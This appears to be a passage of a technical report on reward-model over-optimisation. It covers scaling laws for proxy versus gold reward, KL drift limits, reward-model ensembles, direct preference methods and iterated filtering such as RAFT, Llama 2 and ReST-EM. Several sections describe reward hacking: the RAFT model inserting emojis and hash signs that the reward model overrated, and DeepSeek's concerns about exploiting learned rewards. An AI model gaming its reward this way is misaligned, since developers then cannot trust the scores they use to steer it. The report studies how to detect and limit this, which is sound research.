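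Mapping this curve in detail with human judges is expensive because the differences are small and each point needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model instead. Most later work on over-optimisation builds on their measurements.

### A reward model in place of people

The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained early language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the true quality.

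1. A source model from the GPT-3 family, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they reserved 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.
4. They optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and the gold reward along the way.

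The scores were shifted so that the source model's average was zero, and the gold scores were scaled to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means an improvement of one standard deviation over the source model's average.

### Two laws for the gold reward

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward continued to rise. Gao and colleagues described the curves using d, the square root of the drift:

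best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method, and researchers must fit them to data. In the best-of-n law, a is the rate at which quality first improves, and b determines how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold for very small drift.

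The square root appears because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. In the Canberra example, raising the long answer's probability from 50% to 55% gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, and raising it to 60% gives 0.020. The second change gains twice as much reward as the first but causes four times as much drift.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit of the same form. Suppose the true rewards of the source model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If selection causes a drift of K nats, a standard inequality shows that the gain in average true reward is at most

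K/t + t·σ²/2

for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A drift of 4 nats can therefore improve the average by at most 2.8 standard deviations. By symmetry, it cannot lower the average by more than that either. This is a real guarantee from a KL limit, but a loose one, and it depends on the normal distribution holding even for very rare answers.

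Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from experiments with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. The law also predicted the further decline when they then raised n to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

It describes averages over many prompts, but single prompts can behave erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes (0.55). The gold model scored the wrong pothole answer above the correct one, which shows that its scores are also only a stand-in for human judgement.

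### Finding the peak

The best-of-n law gives the point at which more selection starts to lower quality. The slope of d(a − b·d) is a − 2b·d, which reaches zero at

d = a/(2b).

The drift at the peak is the square of this, a²/(4b²), and the gold reward there is a²/(4b).

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a drift of 4 nats. The best-of-n formula gives this drift when n is about 147.

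| n | Drift (nats) | d | Gold reward if a = 1 and b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The top of the curve is very flat. Any n from about 30 to 1,000 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain, so there is little reason to aim for the exact peak. With n = 30, developers would need only a fifth as many samples as at the peak, and the data would drift from the source model by only 2.4 nats.

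Real values of a and b require some true labels, which developers can collect on a small scale. Dividing the law by d gives

gold reward/d = a − b·d,

which is a straight line. A stopping point then takes four steps:

1. Set aside some prompts and find the best-of-n winners for several values of n.
2. Ask people, or another trusted check, to score these winners and some unfiltered answers. These labels must be separate from those used to train the proxy, which may look more accurate on its own training data than elsewhere.
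3. Divide each average gain over the unfiltered answers by d, plot the results against d and fit a line. Its intercept is a and its slope is −b.
4. Calculate a/(2b), then collect a few more labels near that point to check the prediction.

In the invented example, the gains measured from labels at n = 4 and n = 64 would be 0.64 and 0.99. Dividing each by its d gives 0.80 and 0.55, and a line through these values plotted against d recovers a = 1 and b = 0.25. Developers could then predict that the gain peaks at 4 nats, having labelled samples only up to 3.2 nats.

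The estimate is sensitive to noise in the labels. If the measured gain at n = 64 were 0.90 instead of 0.99, the predicted peak would move from n = 147 to n = 54. This mistake would reduce the gain by only about 2%, because the curve is flat near the top. Extra labels are most useful when developers want to go well past the values of n they have tested.

The reinforcement learning law peaks where log d = a/b − 1, which makes the stopping point harder to estimate. If a/b is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. Overestimating b by 10% would put the estimated peak at 32 nats, whereas the same error in the best-of-n example would move the estimate only from 4 nats to 3.3.

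### Why quality rises and then falls

Part of the shortfall in true quality comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then favours good answers and lucky ones. If an answer's proxy reward is x above average, its true reward is on average

x × (variance of true reward)/(variance of true reward + variance of noise)

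above average. With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better.

This kind of noise makes the proxy overstate progress, but it cannot explain a fall in quality, because a higher proxy reward still means a better answer on average, however large x becomes. A fall must have another cause, such as heavy-tailed noise or errors that grow as answers become less familiar.

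Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar answers, as in the earlier example of length and quality. On this interpretation, noise accounts for the gap between a and the steeper slope of the proxy reward, and failures on unfamiliar answers account for b. The explanation fits the curves, but the fit does not identify which errors caused the fall. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

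### Proxy size, data and the size of the source model

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and a later peak. In the best-of-n experiments, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With reinforcement learning, a could be the same for all proxy sizes, and only b had to fall as the proxies grew. Developers who have fitted the law for several small reward models can therefore predict roughly how much a larger one would help.

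More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693 (the log of 2). Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons reached a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 lowered this only to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and substantially better gold rewards after optimisation.

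Gao and colleagues expected proxy reward models with the same test loss to be equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of model size and training data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If it holds, a developer could use a proxy's test loss to make a first guess at how far to optimise before collecting new labels.

The 6-billion-parameter source model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This suggests that where to set a drift limit depends more on the reward model than on the source model, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

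### Why one KL limit cannot serve two methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it drifted much further before quality fell. Best-of-n always picks from answers that the source model wrote, so its drift grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning starts each update from the model produced by the previous update. Without a penalty, its drift grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

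A single KL threshold therefore cannot work for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. A limit of 10 nats would allow best-of-60,000, which is well past the point where quality peaks for many proxies, but it might stop reinforcement learning while quality is still improving.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good gauge within one method but a poor way to compare methods. Some changes to a model, such as a new pattern of phrasing, add drift without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially.

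Proxy reward was a better common scale for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against it, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still required a larger rise in proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak.

Reward-filtered finetuning has the same problem, because the finetuned model's drift can differ from the drift of its data. Suppose developers find that true quality under best-of-n selection peaks at 4 nats. A finetuned model with a measured drift of 6 nats may have over-optimised, or it may have learned harmless wording habits from a small training set. To interpret its drift, developers need true labels on answers from models finetuned with the same recipe.

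### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold reward at any given KL stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping training early would.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged, so the gap between the two widened. A developer watching only the proxy would have mistaken the increase for a real improvement.

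This result may not generalise, because Gao and colleagues mostly used default training settings and report some evidence that it is particularly sensitive to them. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself. This indirectly slows drift from the source model. It seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

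If the result holds, a KL penalty probably won't help a team that filters and finetunes any more than a smaller n or fewer training steps would. The penalty may still be convenient, because it lets the team set a limit in advance instead of monitoring each run.

### Improving the reward instead of limiting drift

A better reward can raise the whole curve, which a KL limit cannot do. Developers can refresh the reward model during training by collecting new comparisons on the current model's answers. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit from their reinforcement learning law. Suppose a model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

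k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The gain from using k rounds instead of one is b·d·log k, or about 1.4·b·d for four rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. The calculation assumes new labels in each round, so it gives no reason to expect a benefit from repeated filtering with the same reward model.

An approach that takes fewer resources is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in an open version of the gold reward model experiment (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their source model 1.4 billion and their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators disagree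 at about that rate.

Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer ranks higher by the mean (2 to 1.5), but the second ranks higher by the lowest score (1.5 to 1) and by the mean minus half the variance (1.5 to 0).

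In best-of-n experiments up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of drift, the two cautious scores showed no over-optimisation, with or without label noise. The plain mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold rewards were about 30% higher than those of single reward models when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The drift formula gives the same values for a single reward model and an ensemble, so it doesn't reflect these differences in quality.

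Reinforcement learning still needed a KL penalty. The cautious scores reduced over-optimisation on their own, and a penalty weight of 0.01 removed the rest with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2, and the final model was significantly worse. A KL limit may therefore work best as a secondary safeguard when the reward is already fairly robust. Ensembles can still miss errors, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake and show no disagreement.

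### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the source model. The log of the density ratio, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward.

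Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each at seven values of β. They measured win rate as how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When the constraint on drift was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Developers who evaluate only the final model could miss such a peak.

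The smallest model drifted furthest and over-optimised almost immediately. In direct methods, the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a smaller model also means a worse reward. This would explain the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the source model hardly mattered.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL, did about as well, and this is the form of the best-of-n law. These data support the square root of KL as the scale but do not favour one law over the other. *RePO* (2025), a paper on another direct method, fitted the reinforcement learning law to GPT-4 win rates after replacing the square root of KL with the implicit reward margin, which is the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and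 rejected answers. A good fit is weak evidence that KL itself causes the decline, because the same curve can also fit other measures that grow during training.

Direct methods also have a source of error that ordinary supervised finetuning lacks. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two contradictory comparisons, one preferring answer A to B and the other preferring B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is equally low for a model that splits its probability between them and for one that almost always writes a third answer that appears nowhere in the data. Supervised finetuning on filtered answers does not have this problem, because its loss rises whenever the kept answers become less probable. The results for direct methods therefore suggest a risk for reward-filtered finetuning but do not show how large it is.

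### Replications in 2025 and 2026

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose known answers make a gold reward model unnecessary. Under several reward models, accuracy rose with n and then fell, as the gold reward had in earlier experiments. The earlier decline is therefore unlikely to be just a result of using one model to judge another. Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each answer's reward removed the decline in accuracy over the range tested, in line with the results for ensembles.

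Other work shows that quality need not peak when the proxy is imperfect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which strong selection must eventually lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises the outcomes that analysis allows: quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It also notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is harmless, because the answers keep the same ranking. Developers using a new reward model should therefore check that a peak exists before fitting a law that assumes one. Labels at three or four values of n may be enough to reveal an early decline.

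Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve, and Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. Selection can then do no better than to pick the best relevant answer among those compared. The best of m normally distributed rewards is about σ√(2·log m) above average, so the gain from data grows with the square root of log M. Together with the limit from drift, this gives

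gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K),

where K is again the drift in nats.

The experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The source model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. It held for both best-of-n and the KL-regularised optimum, and it also held with noisy labels. This close fit matters more than the proof, because the theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are unrelated, while real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones.

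A KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of drift, so a team that found a good limit of 4 nats with 30,000 comparisons might try 6.3 with 300,000. For best-of-n, this means raising n from about 147 to about 1,480. Because the formula levels off instead of falling, it can help estimate where further drift stops helping, but not how much quality a model loses beyond that point.

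## Repeated rounds of filtering: RAFT, Llama 2 and ReST-EM

Training on best-of-n winners can at most make a model as good as best-of-n sampling from its source, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out. To go further, developers sample from the finetuned model, filter its answers and train again. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found this far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting model. Repeated rounds also make it easy for the model to drift far from its source.

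### How drift compounds

Suppose that each round's model imitates its filtered data exactly. An answer from the round-one model is then the best of n source answers. Round two keeps the best of n such answers, which is the best of n² source answers. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-n, gives the general rule: k rounds of best-of-n equal a single round of best-of-nᵏ from the source model. The best-of-n formula then gives a drift of

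k·log n − 1 + 1/nᵏ.

The table applies this to n = 8. Its last column uses the best-of-n law for gold reward with the same invented constants as before, a = 1 and b = 0.25, so gold reward peaks at 4 nats.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent n | Sum of separate rounds (nats) | Drift from the source (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64 | 2.41 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
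| 3 | 512 | 3.61 | 5.24 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4.82 | 7.32 | 0.88 |

Each round moves the model about 1.20 nats from its predecessor, so the four rounds add up to 4.82 nats, but the final model's KL divergence from the source is 7.32 nats. A team that relied on the sum would think the model was just past the peak, when it had already lost 12% of the possible gain.

The sum is too low because each round's 1.20 nats is an average over answers from the model that round produced. The final model's answers mostly come from the very top of the ranking, and the first round made those almost eight times more probable. Averaged over the final model's answers, the four rounds contribute 2.08, 2.07, 1.97 and 1.20 nats, for a total of 7.32.

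Four rounds of best-of-8 need only 32 draws per prompt, while selecting directly from the source model would need 4,096. Six rounds would reach 11.5 nats with 48 draws, so OpenAI's calculation that 10 nats requires an n of about 60,000 gives little reassurance once developers iterate. One round can make any one answer at most 8 times more probable than it was under the source model, but after four rounds that limit rises to 4,096 times.

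Other filters compound differently, again assuming exact imitation:

- A filter that keeps the top eighth of the current model's answers makes each surviving answer eight times more probable every round. Its drifts add up exactly, to 8.32 nats after four rounds.
- A filter with a fixed threshold causes no drift after the first round, because the model already writes only answers that pass.
- A filter that samples the KL-regularised optimum, with the penalty β measured from the previous round's model, multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) every round. After k rounds the result is the same as one round with a penalty of β/k.

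Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide most of the drift. In the Canberra example, three rounds of best-of-2 raise the probability of the long answer from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.94 and 0.996. The drift from the previous round is 0.13, 0.12 and then 0.05 nats, so the model seems to be stabilizing. But the drift from the source is 0.13, 0.46 and then 0.67 nats, and by the third round the model almost never writes the short answer.

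In practice, finetuned models do not match the filtered data exactly, so developers cannot calculate the total KL divergence from n and the number of rounds. They need to keep the original source model and measure every later model against it, using fresh answers from the later model. Also measuring each model against the one from the previous round helps identify which round caused a sudden change.

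### RAFT

RAFT (reward-ranked finetuning) is the simplest iterated method. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested it on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They used HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They first finetuned the model on the preferred replies to get their source model. Their reward model had 3 billion parameters, and it matched people's choices on about 75% of held-out comparisons.

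In each round, Dong and colleagues drew 2,048 prompts from a pool of about 82,000, sampled K answers to each from the current model, and kept the answer with the highest reward. K was 8, 16 or 32, and answers were limited to 128 new tokens. They then finetuned the current model on the kept answers for two epochs. They stopped when the reward no longer rose, which took 15 to 18 rounds with K = 8 and 10 to 12 with the larger values. If each finetuned model had exactly imitated the distribution of kept answers, 15 rounds with K = 8 would be equivalent to picking the best of about 35 trillion answers from the source model, a drift of about 30 nats.

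The rewards show that training fell far short of this. Before any finetuning, the best of eight source answers had an average reward of 2.48, so exact imitation would have reached that level in one round. After all its rounds, the K = 8 model averaged 2.14, up from 0.77 at the start. With K = 32, the first selection averaged 3.43 and the final model 2.29. The comparison is rough, because Dong and colleagues tested the final models at a lower sampling temperature. Still, the later rounds seem to have served mainly to make up for incomplete learning in the earlier ones. Drift may have been larger than the rewards suggest, since a model can also pick up habits of wording that earn no reward.

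### Ranking answers by reward and drift

RAFT has an optional KL penalty, which changes how the filter ranks answers. Instead of the plain reward, the filter uses

reward − β · log(current model's probability / source model's probability).

Suppose β is 0.1 and two candidates have rewards of 2.0 and 1.8. Training has already raised the log-probability of the first by 5 nats and the second by 1 nat. Their adjusted rewards are 1.5 and 1.7, so the second ranks higher. The adjustment requires running both models over every candidate, including those the filter rejects.

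The penalty is zero in round one for any β, because the current model is still the source model, so the ratio is 1 for every answer and its log is 0. The first round therefore selects and trains as it would without a penalty. This gap is significant because Dong and colleagues observed that finetuning changed the model considerably at the start. They add that RAFT may not outperform PPO when developers want only a slight change.

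For the same reason, the penalty cannot keep a newly overrated kind of answer out of the training data. It counts against such answers only after training has made them more common. In an early version of the experiments, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with emojis and hash signs, and the language model soon began putting them in random places. Dong and colleagues noticed because the filtered answers were rapidly becoming less diverse. They fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before training.

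Even in later rounds, the penalty affects only which candidate is selected, so training for two epochs on the selected candidates can move the model further than the ranking accounts for.

Dong and colleagues compared four values of β with K = 8. Perplexity here measures how well a model predicts held-out replies that people preferred, and lower is better.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
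| Source model | 0.772 | 3.78 |
| RAFT, β = 0 | 2.143 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, β = 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.95 |
| RAFT, β = 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.95 |
| RAFT, β = 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.95 |

The strongest penalty reduced the reward gain by about 8% compared with training without a penalty. Most of that loss appeared at β = 0.01, and a penalty ten times stronger lowered the reward by only another 0.009, which may be noise. The penalty did not improve perplexity and barely changed measures of vocabulary diversity. Dong and colleagues plotted each model's KL divergence from the source model by round and found that larger penalties kept it lower. They conclude that the penalty mainly trades reward for a smaller change to the model, and that teams without an explicit KL limit may prefer to omit it and save computation.

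This tradeoff does not show whether the penalty improved the answers, because the rewards in the table come from the same reward model that selected the training data. The 8% loss in reward could reflect a loss of real quality or only of habits that the reward model overrates. Telling these apart would require human labels, or a separate gold reward, for the models at each β.

People compared RAFT's K = 32 and K = 8 models on 100 prompts. They preferred the K = 32 model 40 times and the K = 8 model 24 times, and called the rest ties. The stronger selection at K = 32 therefore probably hadn't harmed quality yet, although 100 prompts are too few to be sure about a difference of this size.

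Dong and colleagues did find over-optimisation in a separate experiment, where they used their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and ran RAFT with proxy reward models of 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward rose and then fell, as it did with PPO. With the smaller proxy, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO but then lost a lot of its gain. The decline was much smaller with the larger proxy.

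The fall typically began when the proxy reward levelled off or slowed, so the researchers recommend stopping early. RAFT, however, normally continues until the reward has hovered around the same level for three rounds. A team using RAFT should save the model after every round and compare several of the saved versions on trusted labels, including some from before the plateau.

### Why a strong penalty can backfire

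*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared RAFT with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method. Like RAFT, RLOO samples several answers to each prompt, but it learns from all of them. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others, then raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to the difference. Both methods can use the same KL-adjusted reward.

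The comparison used the open 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and HH-RLHF prompts, with two samples per prompt. At β = 0.1, the two methods reached the same KL divergence from the source model, but RLOO earned a higher reward. At β = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to RAFT's reliance on the top-ranked answer. When a strong penalty changes which answer ranks first, it changes everything RAFT learns from that prompt.

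The Canberra example shows how this can increase drift. Suppose training has raised the long answer's probability from 50% to 60%, its reward is 1 higher than the short answer's, and β is 3. The KL-regularised optimum is then 58%, so the model should move back slightly. The adjusted rewards are 0.45 for the long answer and 0.67 for the short one. Best-of-2 now keeps the short answer unless both draws are long, so only 36% of the selected answers are long. The model had drifted 0.02 nats from the source model towards the long answer, and the data meant to correct this are 0.04 nats from the source model towards the short answer.

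If the model learned these data exactly, the next round would reverse the ranking and push it to 59%, and the round after that would bring it down to 35%. A ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, so the filter makes the same large correction for a small excess as for a large one. RLOO would take a smaller step because it uses the size of the gap between the adjusted rewards, which is 0.22 here.

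Ahmadian and colleagues' lowest β was the highest that Dong and colleagues tried. The two studies used different reward models, so their values of β are not strictly comparable, but their results are consistent. A mild penalty on the ranking limits drift with only a small loss of reward, while a strong one is unreliable. A team that needs a tight limit would probably do better to filter less strictly, run fewer rounds or penalise drift in the training loss.

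RAFT was also more sensitive than RLOO to noise in the reward. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5, RAFT's reward fell much more than RLOO's at 3 and 5. Dong and colleagues had found RAFT fairly robust to noise, but they compared it with PPO and used noise with a standard deviation of 1. Independent noise like this mostly slows learning, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation.

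They did compare the models' answers with reference answers, using GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged over three combinations of model and dataset, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons with two samples per prompt and RAFT won 56.1%. With four samples, the figures were 61.9% and 59.5%. The narrowing gap suggests that RAFT is at the greatest disadvantage when it has few candidates to choose from. Dong and colleagues had used at least eight per prompt.

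### Llama 2 and the return of earlier samples

Large developers have often tried to limit the effects of repeated filtering without a KL term. Meta's Llama 2 chat models went through five successive versions, which *Llama 2* (2023) calls RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For each version, the latest 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to every prompt, and Meta finetuned on the answers its current reward model scored highest. Meta used only this method until V4, and after that also ran PPO on the finetuned model.

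Up to V3, Meta selected training data only from the previous version's samples. The models kept improving overall but lost some abilities. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all previous versions to the training data. The paper reports that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the lost abilities, but gives no figures.

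Mixing old and new samples limits drift because the mixture's KL divergence from the source is never more than the weighted average of its parts' divergences. If half of the data come from round one of the best-of-8 example and half from round four, the drift is at most 4.26 nats, compared with 7.32 for round four alone. Every answer also keeps at least half the probability it had in the round-one data, so good rhymes in the early samples cannot disappear from the training set. These guarantees hold for a plain mixture, but developers select more strictly than before if they pool the samples from all rounds and keep only the one with the highest reward for each prompt.

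Average KL would have been a poor way to detect the lost rhymes. If one prompt in 200 asks for a poem, an extra 5 nats of KL on those prompts raises the average by only 0.025 nats. Meta found the problem by examining the model's answers. Measuring KL separately for different kinds of prompt would make such a change easier to see, but it wouldn't show whether the poems had become worse.

*Llama 2* reports no KL divergence for the filtering rounds. KL appears only in the PPO stage, as a penalty for moving away from the original policy, with β = 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. *Llama 2* also mentions, when discussing sampling temperature, that every new version started from the base model, so Meta may have limited drift this way too.

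Meta also kept updating its reward models with new human comparisons, which it collected as the chat models improved. It then scored the chat models with a separate reward model, trained on a range of public data, to check whether its own reward was diverging from human preferences. It saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped. Llama 2's results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a team repeats the filter with one fixed reward model, as in RAFT.

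The smaller Llama 2 models learned from answers generated by the 70-billion-parameter model. The best-of-n formula gives the KL divergence from the model that wrote the candidates, so it doesn't measure how far the smaller models drifted from their own starting points.

### ReST-EM and restarting from the base model

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) proposed ReST-EM, which finetunes the base model afresh in every round instead of continuing from the previous round's weights. Each round's training data are correct solutions sampled from the latest model. Singh and colleagues explain that restarting minimises drift from the base model and reduces overfitting to the training task.

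The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The theory includes a KL divergence, but it is the forward KL that supervised finetuning already minimises. It pulls the model towards the filtered answers and doesn't hold it near the base model.

Restarting from the base model also doesn't reduce drift in the data, because the samples still come from the latest model. If training reproduced the filtered data exactly, starting from the base and continuing from the previous round would produce identical models. But training is imperfect, so restarting can remove side effects that accumulate in the weights over several rounds, such as changes in behavior on prompts that the training data don't cover.

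The experiments fit this explanation. Singh and colleagues trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on APPS, a set of programming problems, and compared restarting with continuing from the previous round. The two gave similar results on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a different programming test. This is the most direct evidence for restarting, but it comes from one model and one pair of tests. Singh and colleagues did not report KL, so their results don't show whether the restarted model had drifted less.

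Restarting didn't prevent overfitting. On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round. In the second, results on both APPS and HumanEval fell while accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily. Singh and colleagues suspect that the APPS training set, with 2,342 problems, was too small. On MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 training examples, further rounds helped.

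If the model imitated its filtered data exactly, a second round of correctness filtering would gain nothing, because the filter's threshold is fixed and the model would already solve every training problem for which it had found a correct solution. To test whether repeated rounds helped, Singh and colleagues sampled three times the usual number of MATH solutions from the base model and trained once. Accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. After the first round, the model had probably learned enough to write better solutions than the base model, or to solve problems that the base model missed. The gain is small, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat training runs and measure how much results vary by chance.

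*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) measures KL while testing a related idea. It first trains a teacher model, then has a student imitate the teacher for a few steps, which reduces the KL divergence from each round. The experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In a control without the student, training continued from two teacher checkpoints with KL divergences of 0.022 and 0.041. Steady improvement was harder this way, and the paper suggests that errors may have built up between rounds.

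### DeepSeek-R1 and later model reports

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer pipeline, with a restart in the middle, for training DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same name. The company collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning. It then used rejection sampling to build a larger training set, went back to the base model and finetuned it on this set, and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

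The finetuning stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, this stage started again from the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Changes from the first reinforcement learning stage could therefore reach the new model only through the text of the training examples.

DeepSeek's report describes a KL penalty for reinforcement learning but doesn't give a measured divergence from the base model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited change between replacements but set no fixed limit on the total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model trained only with reinforcement learning, went through 26 of these 400-step periods. If each period had reached its KL-regularised optimum under the same reward, the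 final model would have been the optimum under a single penalty with a coefficient 26 times smaller.

DeepSeek relied more on controlling the reward. It scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because it had found that, in large-scale training, learned reward models were vulnerable to reward hacking, where the model being trained exploits errors in the reward. In the second reinforcement learning stage, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

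Other developers have made similar choices about where to start:

- *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training expert models for separate fields, filtering their answers and finetuning the base model on the result for two epochs.
- *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* combines RAFT with a restart. Successive models produce best-of-32 samples, and the starting model then learns from the whole collection, with additional methods to reduce forgetting.
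- *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a July 2026 report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes sampling four answers per question from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Filtering left about a million examples, and the developers used them to retrain the original pretrained checkpoint before a second stage of reinforcement learning.

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes four rounds of adding correct answers from the latest reinforcement-learned model to the finetuning data for the next release. The report credits these rounds with consistent improvement. Hand-written rules removed endless repetition and excessively long reasoning. These rules address some of the cruder symptoms of over-optimisation directly, but they don't measure how far the model has moved.

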